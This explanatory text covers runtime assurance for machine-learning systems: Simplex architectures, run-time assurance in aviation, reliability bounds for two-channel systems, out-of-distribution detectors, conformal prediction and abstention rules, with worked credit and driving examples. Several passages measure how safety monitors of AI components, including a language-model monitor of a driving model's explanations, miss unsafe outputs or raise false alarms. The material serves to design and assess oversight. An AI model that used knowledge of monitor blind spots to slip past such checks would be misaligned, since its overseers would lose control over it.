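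The test cases should come from the system's intended use and should not have been used to train or tune either model. Their correct answers must not come from either model. Suppose a bank's provider runs both credit models on 5,000 applications that meet these conditions. The main model is wrong on 200 and the second model on 250. Both are wrong on 120, compared with about 10 if their errors were independent.

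The second model is therefore right on 80 of the main model's 200 errors, or 40%. If a loan officer reviews every disagreement, the officer will see those 80 applications and another 130 on which only the second model was wrong. The provider can claim that the second model exposes about 40% of the main model's errors, and that reviewing the disagreements means checking 4.2% of applications by hand. Both models are wrong on 2.4% of cases, and the provider can be 95% confident, using a standard calculation for proportions, that the true figure is no higher than about 2.8%.

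If the bank plans to combine the answers automatically, the provider must also compare the combined system with the better model alone. In the programming study, no combination beat the best single model. Any advantage should appear on cases the provider did not use to choose the models or the combining rule.

The provider should also break the results down by type of case. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 applicants are self-employed, and the main model misjudges 40 of them. If the second model also misjudges 36 of those 40, it exposes only 10% of the errors in this group. The overall figure of 40% would overstate how well the backup protects the applicants who need it most.

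## Pairing a model with a simpler independent checker

A second model that does the same job as the first tends to make many of the same mistakes. Engineers can reduce this problem by giving the second component the easier job of checking whether the first model's answer meets a stated safety condition. If the answer fails, a simple backup takes over. This works well when someone can write the condition down, as with the maximum dose of a drug. It works much less well for recognising images, and hardly at all for judging job applicants.

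### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha set out the principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", according to Crenshaw (2008). *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with software that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but only through a small verified component that prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items. The system then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is correct even when the fast program is faulty.

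The method depends on checking being much easier than doing. For a machine's controller, even checking can be hard, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the best one. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore tests only whether the command is safe:

1. A capable but unverified component, such as a learned controller, proposes a command.
2. A simple verified monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to and tests whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
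3. If it could, a switch passes the command on to the machine.
4. If it could not, or if the monitor cannot tell, the switch hands control to the backup, which is also simple and verified.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller provides the skill, but it controls the machine only while the checks allow it. The backup can be slower or clumsier because it only has to keep the machine safe.

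Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for it, and its secondary controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the plane within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The simple components also need protection from the complex one. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt them and that they always run on time. For example, if a learned model and its monitor share a computer, the model must not be able to use up the memory the monitor needs.

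In the traditional design, the backup stays in control once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it during operation. Its test cases include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. Returning control is useful when the unsafe proposal was a rare error, because the system would otherwise lose the better controller permanently.

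### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM published *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) for unmanned aircraft. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. Manufacturers normally have to show before certification that each critical component is sound. The ASTM practice lets them use a component without that evidence, including one based on machine learning, if assured components limit what it can do.

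These assured components are a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, as in Simplex, plus an input manager that checks the sensor data. The input manager matters because even a perfect monitor will give the wrong output if its altitude reading is wrong.

ASTM's worked example is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force has installed a version of it on F-16 fighters. The unassured component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The pilot flies the plane until impact is imminent. An autopilot then performs a recovery manoeuvre, and the pilot regains control once the plane's path is clear of the terrain.

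The protection extends only to conditions that both the monitor and a recovery function cover. ASTM also advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate, to prevent rapid switching back and forth, and not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed component. Run-time assurance also lets makers of learned components update the unassured part after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

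The AI Act does not require providers of high-risk systems to follow this practice, but the practice could be evidence of the state of the art for systems that control something physical.

### When the switch must act

ASTM distinguishes between the bounds that the system must never cross and an earlier threshold at which the monitor triggers the recovery, because switching only once the machine is in danger is too late. The gap between the two has to be large enough for the recovery to work.

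Suppose a learned controller drives a shuttle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the backup is an emergency brake that reduces the speed by 5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The braking itself takes 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres. If half a second passes before the brakes act, the shuttle travels another 10 metres, which makes 50. A monitor that triggered the brake at 40 metres would leave only 30 metres for braking, and the shuttle would hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

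Even a 50-metre threshold is too short if the learned controller is accelerating when the monitor intervenes. If the shuttle gains 3 metres per second every second during the delay, it covers 10.4 metres, reaches 21.5 metres per second and then needs 46.2 metres to brake. The threshold must be about 57 metres, plus a margin for sensor error. On a wet road that halves the braking force, it rises to about 103 metres. If the sensors can only detect obstacles up to 50 metres away, no threshold will work at this speed, and the shuttle has to drive more slowly.

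A larger threshold also causes more unnecessary stops, because in traffic there is often something within 57 metres. The designer can reduce these stops by continuously adjusting the threshold to measured speed and road conditions, but this makes the monitor more complicated and harder to verify.

The calculation assumes that the backup works as specified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to deal with this assumption: engineers can verify the backup thoroughly in advance, or the system can check the backup's plan during operation and keep the most recent plan that passed. With the second approach, the shuttle would follow a new command only if it had already found a safe way to stop afterwards, and would otherwise carry out the last safe stop it had calculated. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime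 Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that this kind of check can replace advance verification, and used it to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. Engineers then have to trust the check and its prediction of the machine's movements instead of the backup.

### A bound that does not assume independence

Separately built channels tend to fail together on hard inputs, so engineers cannot simply multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that multiplication is justified when one channel is simple enough that it might be perfect.

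Their work grew out of one author's experience with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim believably that it has no faults. Instead, it had to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

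Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

If pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01, the pair fails with a probability of at most 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 demands.

The proof starts from the fact that the pair never fails if B is perfect, so a failure requires both that B is imperfect and that A fails. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The pair's probability of failure is then at most the probability that B is imperfect and A fails. Whether B is imperfect depends on its design and is the same for every demand, so knowing it gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

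For two ordinary channels, engineers also need to know how much the channels' hard inputs overlap, which is the covariance term in Littlewood and Miller's model. That term is unnecessary here because the worst-case assumption is already that an imperfect B fails on every input where A fails.

The result partly describes confidence in the design. In the example, B has a 99% chance of being perfect, in which case the pair never fails through a design fault. If B is imperfect (a 1% chance), the pair may fail as often as A alone, on 1 in 1,000 demands. The figure of 1 in 100,000 is the weighted average of these two cases.

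Assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the developers of B may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate allowance for causes that would defeat both channels. They suggest 0.00001, which matches a recommended limit for British nuclear systems and doubles the result to about 0.00002. If pA and pB were both 0.0001, their product would be only 1 in 100 million, but the allowance would keep the total at about 0.00001. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later examined linked doubts for a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

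### Why a learned checker hardly qualifies

The bound is useful only if engineers have strong evidence that B will never fail in a way that matters. As such evidence, Littlewood and Rushby list a precise specification, a formal proof that the software meets it, and tests without a single failure. They consider values of pB between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for such a channel. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the developers must then replace the channel.

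If a learned checker misses 5% of unsafe outputs in testing, its developers know it is imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound is pA. The checker may still prevent many failures, but the provider has to measure how many, as with any second model.

A learned checker would not be enough even if it made no errors in testing, because its developers would have to prove that it is right on every input it might receive, and nobody can state precisely what "right" means for camera images. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a related reason for keeping machine learning out of the monitor's safety checks: these checks need more assurance than the learned component, and machine learning may make their behaviour impossible to verify.

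The complex channel does not have to be very reliable. If a learned controller proposes an unsafe command on 2% of occasions and pB is 1%, the probability that the pair lets one through is at most 0.02%, before allowing for common causes. This makes the method attractive for learned components, which often have far higher error rates than conventional safety software.

### Choosing the right condition

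Even a monitor that works perfectly is only as useful as the condition it tests. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005, two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault had prevented the fuel computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. They argue that a check on how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have given an earlier warning and probably few false alarms.

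On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the monitor made an emergency worse by working as specified. Its designers had assumed that no airliner would roll faster than 40 degrees per second, so it treated any higher reading as faulty data. The plane was stalling and rolling faster than that, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

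Proving the monitor's code correct would not have helped in this case, because the error was in the condition. A condition's reliability in identifying real danger varies by situation, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as something to measure. They also recommend taking conditions from the safety analysis of the whole system, because software often meets its own detailed requirements while the system around it is failing.

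### Which outputs have a checkable condition

Checking a dose limit requires little more than addition and a clock. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. The patient is the untrusted component, and the pump must remain safe however often the patient presses the button. A monitor can refuse any dose that would raise the total for the past few hours above the prescribed maximum. The same monitor could limit a learned dosing program. However, if a nurse enters ten times the intended maximum, the monitor will allow an overdose.

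Separation distances are also fairly easy to state, but the monitor needs the obstacles' positions to check them. If it gets these from the same image-recognition model that the controller uses, neither will detect an obstacle that the model misses. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, including Sha, 2022) addresses such faults in obstacle detection.

Image recognition itself is much harder to check. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains that a conventional monitor would need another way to establish what is in the image, and for complex visual tasks there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network. Rules about the network's internal values can't fill this gap, because nobody can relate those values to a hazard.

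For a model that finds the runway during landing, Dario and colleagues instead wrote a rule that the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within set angles of approach, and not tilted too far. Position and motion sensors can confirm all of this without using the image. When the researchers added fog, blur or noise to the test images, the aircraft's position stayed the same, so the rule could not detect the problem. The rule can establish that the model is working in the conditions it was designed for, but not whether it has found the runway.

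| Output | Condition a simple checker can test | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | Total stays below the prescribed maximum | A dose below the maximum that is wrong for the patient |
| Vehicle path | Enough distance to stop before any detected obstacle | An obstacle that the sensors missed |
| Runway position in an image | Aircraft is within the expected approach | The wrong strip of ground marked as the runway |
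| Rank of a job applicant | Score is in range and required qualifications are present | A suitable applicant ranked too low |

Ranking job applicants is the hardest case in the table because the serious error is a wrong judgement, and no formula defines the right judgement. A simple program that could tell whether a ranking was fair could do most of the ranking itself, so the employer would hardly need the model.

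### Partial checks for judgements about people

Some errors in such systems do violate a rule, and a provider can catch these with simple checks. Range limits catch a credit score of 1,200 on a scale that ends at 1,000, or a negative income. Consistency rules catch contradictions, such as a CV program that extracts ten years of experience for an applicant who left school two years ago. A checker can also enforce legal requirements that are absolute. If a driving job requires a particular licence, it can stop the system from shortlisting applicants without one and from rejecting applicants for lacking a licence they have. In a benefits system, it can recalculate any amount that the law fixes by formula.

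A simple checker can only partly test for discrimination. It can confirm that the model never receives an applicant's sex, but the model may infer it from a women's college or a gap in employment. The provider can also submit the same CV with a different name and compare the scores.

Random variation complicates that comparison. In a classification experiment on public services, *Beyond accuracy* (2026) found that two runs of an unchanged system disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. Over five runs, 5.42% of the questions changed label at least once. If a hiring tool varied at the same rate, a provider who changed the names on 1,000 CVs would see about 28 decisions change by chance. The provider therefore also has to rerun the unchanged CVs and compare how often decisions change with and without the new names. Repeated runs can expose unstable decisions, but they won't reveal that a model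 rejects the same suitable applicant every time.

These checks are worth having because they require few resources and are easy to verify. The Littlewood–Rushby argument can still apply to the errors they cover, but a provider cannot extend it to the fairness of a ranking or the accuracy of a credit score.

### Measured detection and false alarms

Recent tests on a driving model show that simple rules can fall well short when the condition they check is hard to express. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model that writes a short explanation of its next manoeuvre and then generates a path for the following 6.4 seconds. The paper tested whether a monitor could detect paths that did not match the explanation, such as a turn into the kerb after the words "change lane".

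The researchers judged 50 of 150 explanations unreliable, mostly because the explanations misdescribed the scene. They tested the monitors on the other 100 cases, in which 26 paths were inconsistent with their explanations and 9 were unsafe. One monitor used fixed rules to match phrases with movements. Others used a language model to compare the explanation with the path, with or without data on the vehicle's position in its lane. The researchers also tested a rule that raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the vehicle could reach in two seconds.

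| Monitor | Inconsistent paths caught (of 26) | False alarms on consistent paths (of 74) | Unsafe paths caught (of 9) | False alarms on safe paths (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for phrases and movements | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path only | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path and lane data | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Two-second distance rule | Not applicable | Not applicable | 4 | 33 |

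The two-second rule is easy to state and verify, but it missed five of the nine unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 36% of the safe ones. Because there were only nine unsafe paths, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The false-alarm rate is more certain and is too high for an automatic emergency stop.

The best monitor caught 81% of the inconsistent paths, with false alarms on 5% of the consistent ones. Better information improved results more than a better model did. Even a small language model with lane data outperformed Claude Opus 5.5 without it on a combined measure of detection and false alarms. But a language model is neither simple nor verified, so the Littlewood–Rushby bound doesn't support counting it toward the system's reliability. The driving model also plans ten times a second, so a 5% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every two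 seconds if ordinary driving resembled the test set.

Consistency also does not guarantee safety. Two of the nine unsafe paths matched their explanations, so even a perfect consistency check would have accepted them. The researchers had removed the unreliable explanations by hand, but the monitor would receive them in live use.

Some monitors learn to predict failure from the behaviour of the model they supervise. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested one on robots, mostly in simulation, and reports false alarms on 8% to 9% of successful attempts in most conditions. Under "compound drift", where failures were frequent, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%. In one set of tasks, the monitor gave an early alarm on 48% of failed attempts. An alarm counted as early if it came within the time the fastest successful attempt took, which may still be too late for a backup to prevent the failure.

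## Detecting unfamiliar or doubtful inputs and declining to answer

A simple checker catches only the errors that someone has expressed as a rule. A provider can reduce the remaining errors by having the system decline doubtful cases and pass them to a fallback, such as a loan officer. Engineers call this selective prediction. It helps only if the system can tell doubtful cases from safe ones and the fallback handles the doubtful ones better than the system would.

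### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

Some monitors decline out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. Others decline inputs that the model is likely to get wrong, even if they resemble that data. Many inputs are both unfamiliar and hard, but an input can be only one of these.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show that a classifier can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. Their classifier sorted small photographs into ten categories. Doubling the photos' brightness reduced its accuracy from 94% to 80%. At four times the normal brightness, accuracy was only 38%, but the classifier still recognised one badly overexposed cat. It also misclassified a frog in an unaltered photo. A monitor that declined only unfamiliar photos would have blocked the correct answer about the cat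 and let through the wrong one about the frog.

The same happens with loan applications. The first applicant from a newly opened branch may be unfamiliar but easy to assess. At the bank with the currency bug, an applicant who earns 8,000 zloty looks like an ordinary applicant who earns 8,000 euros, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs won't flag the application.

Guérin and colleagues also tested what share of a classifier's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They simulated the detector by using the known labels, and ran 54 tests on two neural networks. In 18 of the tests, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the classifier had no category for. In most of these 18, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or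 altered to cause errors.

The share of errors that the perfect detector misses would probably be much higher in ordinary use, where unfamiliar inputs are rarer than in these tests. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs belong to no known category and that the classifier is wrong on 5% of the others. It then makes 100 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 495 on familiar ones. The detector catches only the 100, so it misses 83% of all the errors.

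Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, rather than by whether it detects unfamiliar inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. The choice affects which monitor looks best, because the six that Guérin and colleagues compared ranked differently on the two tasks. Their standard is also clearer, since nobody can say at what brightness a photo becomes unfamiliar.

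Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still worthwhile because a provider can measure a model's error rate only on the kinds of cases it has collected, so it has no evidence that the model works on new kinds.

### Scores from the model's output

The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the scores z₁ to z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

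p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The classifier chooses the category with the largest probability, and the monitor declines the case if that probability is below a threshold.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found a model's maximum probability surprisingly useful for detecting errors. For small photographs, a correctly classified photo had a higher maximum probability than a misclassified one in 93% of random pairs. For film reviews, the figure was 82%. But the probabilities were misleading. The model's average confidence was 80% on photos it misclassified, and a model that reads handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

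One reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a model with three categories gives one input the scores 10, 5 and 0, and another the scores 6, 1 and −4. The maximum probability is 99.3% for both, although the second input has much weaker support for every category.

The energy score keeps this information. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

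E(x) = −T × log(e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

where T is a constant that they usually set to 1. Training pushes the energy of familiar inputs down, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar one. In the example, the energies are −10.01 and −6.01, and a threshold of −8 would separate the two inputs. To set the threshold, engineers typically choose the value at which the monitor accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

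With that setting and a classifier of small photographs, the softmax method wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 33% for the energy score. Liu and colleagues reduced the energy score's error rate to about 3% by also training the model on a large collection of unrelated images. A provider can do the same only if it can find examples that resemble the unfamiliar inputs its system will meet.

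### Distance from the training data

A neural network converts its input into a list of internal numbers, called features, before it computes the scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far a new input's features are from those of the training examples:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record their features.
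2. Calculate the average features μ_c for each category c, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around these averages.
3. For a new input with features h(x), calculate its distance from each average and keep the smallest.

The confidence score is the negative of that smallest distance:

M(x) = max over c of −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to a deviation where training examples vary little. With a single feature that averages 50, a value of 65 has a distance of 9 if the standard deviation is 5, but only 1 if it is 15.

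Lee and colleagues trained a network on small photographs and tested it on pictures of house numbers. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the softmax method detected 32% of the house numbers and the basic distance method detected 55%. Adding slight noise to each input and combining distances from several layers of the network raised detection to 96%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance to nearby training examples instead of to category averages.

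Newer methods are better, but they still perform poorly on images close to the training data. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared detectors on a large image classifier. The table gives their false-positive rates in percent, which measure how often a detector confuses familiar and unfamiliar images.

| Detector | Average of five image sets | Hardest set | iNaturalist set |
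|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.9 | 80.9 | 37.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.6 | 87.4 | 31.9 |
| Vendi novelty score | 39.2 | 70.0 | 15.2 |
| ASH, another published method | 94.8 | 95.7 | 94.2 |

The last row shows that a published method can do far worse than the simple baseline on a particular network, so a provider has to test a detector on its own model. A detector's settings also may not carry over to other kinds of data. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on everyday photographs, so its experiments included a new search for settings on each benchmark.

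### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a confidence score, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. A system can use it to decline any case for which the set has more than one answer. The usual procedure for a classifier is:

1. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, such as 10%.
2. Collect n calibration cases with known answers that the model has not trained on.
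3. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it s.
5. For a new case, include every answer whose probability is at least 1 − s.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 calibration cases and an α of 10%, s is the 900th score. Suppose s is 0.7. The set then includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If a credit model gives an applicant 80% for "approve" and 20% for "reject", the set contains only "approve". At 60% and 40%, the set contains both answers, and the application goes to a loan officer.

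*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the method requires no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. A bad model produces larger sets, but the guarantee still holds. The data must be exchangeable, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one unchanging population meet this condition. A recession that changes who applies for loans violates it, so the guarantee does not cover the unfamiliar inputs that worry a provider most.

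The guarantee also does not limit the error rate among the cases the system decides itself. In a yes/no task, a set with both answers always contains the right one, so every error occurs in a set with a single answer. If the bank has 1,000 applicants and an α of 10%, about 100 sets miss the right answer. If 600 applicants get a single answer, the model is wrong on about 17% of the cases it decides. A provider that wants at most 10% errors among those cases needs to use a stricter setting and test that error rate directly.

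Finally, the guarantee is an average over all applicants. If 2% of applicants are self-employed, it could hold at 90% overall with about 91% for employees and 50% for the self-employed. A provider can calibrate separately for each group it can identify if the group has enough cases, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that a guarantee for each particular input is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

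### When to hand a case over

A system should hand a case over when its own answer would cost more, on average, than the fallback's. Let p be the probability that the model is wrong on this case, C the cost of an error, F the cost of using the fallback, and q the probability that the fallback is wrong. The model's answer has an expected cost of pC, and the fallback's has an expected cost of F + qC. The system should therefore hand over when

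pC > F + qC

Dividing by C gives the threshold:

p > F/C + q

If an error causes a loss of 100, using the fallback causes a loss of 5, and the fallback is wrong 4% of the time, then handing over is better when the model's chance of being wrong is above 9% (5/100 + 4%). At a 15% chance, the expected loss is 15 if the model answers and 9 if it hands over.

Giving errors more weight lowers the threshold for handing over, but never below the fallback's error rate of 4%. At an error weight of 1,000, the threshold is 4.5%. When the model's chance of error is below 4%, it is more reliable than the fallback, so handing over would only add mistakes.

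*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces such rules to work by Chow in 1970, who derived the best trade-off between errors and the penalty for rejecting a case. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a version of the rule to test language models that answer questions from a collection of documents. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and a refusal earns nothing, so answering raises the expected score only if the system is more than 80% sure. This is the same formula with a perfect fallback. An error scores 5 points less than a correct answer and a refusal scores 1 point less, which gives an error threshold of 20%.

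Ordinary accuracy scores give no points for either a wrong answer or a refusal, so a system loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state how confident a system must be to answer, for example 90%, with a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer.

The rule needs realistic values for all its terms, and the loss assigned to an error should include harm to the person affected. If wrongly rejecting a good customer costs the bank 20, the threshold based on the bank's loss alone is 29%. If the applicant loses another 80 and that loss is included, the threshold falls to 9%. The Act counts damage to fundamental rights as harm, so a provider can hardly leave out the applicant's loss.

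The fallback's error rate should be estimated from the cases it will receive, which are harder than average. A loan officer who errs on 4% of all applications may err on 12% of the doubtful ones, which would raise the threshold from 9% to 17%. The calculation also assumes that the officer has time for every referred case.

The model's estimated error probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that among test cases with an estimated error probability of 9%, the model should be wrong on about 9%. Raw softmax probabilities often aren't calibrated, so a provider has to check them against cases with known answers and correct them before applying the rule.

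### The risk–coverage curve

Each threshold determines the system's coverage, the share of cases it answers itself, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. If the confidence scores are useful, risk falls as the system declines more cases.

The table shows some points on such a curve for an invented credit model with 10,000 applications. The total cost uses the values from the example above and includes the fallback's errors.

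| Hand over when estimated error exceeds | Coverage | Wrong answers by the model | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 100% | 400 | 4.0% | 40,000 |
| 20% | 95% | 240 | 2.5% | 28,500 |
| 9% | 90% | 175 | 1.9% | 26,500 |
| 2% | 70% | 75 | 1.1% | 34,500 |

The 9% threshold has the lowest total cost, as the formula predicts. The 2% threshold has lower risk, but it sends loan officers 2,000 more applications that the model would have handled more cheaply.

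A provider comparing systems needs to know both how many questions each one answers and how often those answers are correct. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions, with 99% of its answers correct, and another that answers 80%, with 90% correct. The first model answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers only about 5% correctly, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also be 99% correct on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare risk at the same coverage. To compare whole risk-coverage curves, researchers calculate the area under each, and a smaller area is better.

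### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 95 of these. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real.

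The share of alarms that are real depends on the mix of inputs as much as on the detector. If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, 68% of the alarms would be real. If only 1% were unfamiliar, as in the original example, the detector would have to wrongly flag less than 1% of familiar inputs for half of its alarms to be real.

Some common measures of detectors don't reflect this problem. One is how often a detector rates a random error as more doubtful than a random correct answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel report 93% on this measure for a classifier of small photographs, but the measure does not depend on how common errors are. They therefore also report precision, the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all levels of detection. It was only 43%, because the classifier misclassified just 5% of the photos.

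A false alarm can still be useful, because a loan officer may correct an error on a familiar application. A provider can use the abstention rule to decide whether to refer all the flagged cases. Suppose the model is wrong on half of the unfamiliar inputs and on 4% of the familiar ones, including those the detector flags by mistake. Its average error rate on the 590 flagged cases is about 11%, which is above the 9% threshold, so referring them all saves money. If the model is wrong on only 30% of unfamiliar inputs, the average falls to about 8%, and referring them all costs more than it saves.

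### Blind spots and limits of theory

A detector of unfamiliar inputs has to tell them apart from familiar ones, but it usually learns from familiar inputs alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that under some conditions no algorithm can learn to do this reliably. They also find that some of these conditions may not hold in practice, and identify settings in which learning is possible.

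*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more favourable result by relaxing the definition of learning. The strict definition requires the same number of training examples to be enough whatever the distribution of the data. If the number may depend on the distribution, several of the negative results become positive. However, a provider does not know the true distribution and so may not know how many examples are enough.

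Detectors can still work in practice despite these results, and Garov and Chaudhuri say that they work reasonably well. But a measured detection rate applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input in the test. A detector that catches 95% of foreign-language CVs may catch very few CVs in a new file format.

The detector may also miss the same problems as the model, because the softmax, energy and distance scores all come from the model it is meant to check. Suppose a credit model ignores the applicant's employer because it never mattered in the training data. When a large factory announces that it will close, its workers' applications will have the same features as before, and none of these scores will change. A separate detector that analyses the applications directly might detect a sudden rise in applicants from one employer, but it would also flag many differences that do not affect the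 model's accuracy.

Some monitors instead look for signs of error in the outputs. Dario and colleagues describe one for object detection that raises an alarm when an object has an abnormal size or disappears between video frames. The monitor can reveal an unstable answer, but not an object that the model misses in every frame.

A provider can also estimate whether the model's accuracy has fallen across a batch of new inputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for this on 29 datasets. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificial corruption of images, but not for every complex change in real data. A provider therefore still needs a regular sample of live cases with correct answers from another source.

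### Groups that benefit less

Declining to answer in doubtful cases can improve average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). In each dataset, models tended to rely on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it.

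In a task that involved judging how the meanings of two sentences relate, the model declined half of all cases. This raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% in the next-lowest group, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In another task, predicting hair colour from photographs, accuracy in the lowest group fell as the model declined more cases. The model had higher confidence in its wrong answers for that group than in its right ones, so it declined too many cases it would have answered correctly.

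In another dataset, models had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, including the undiagnosed patients who most need it to be right. As models declined more cases, accuracy in the worst-served group sometimes improved slightly and sometimes got worse.

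Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread them evenly across the groups. The real models did substantially worse for the worst-served group.

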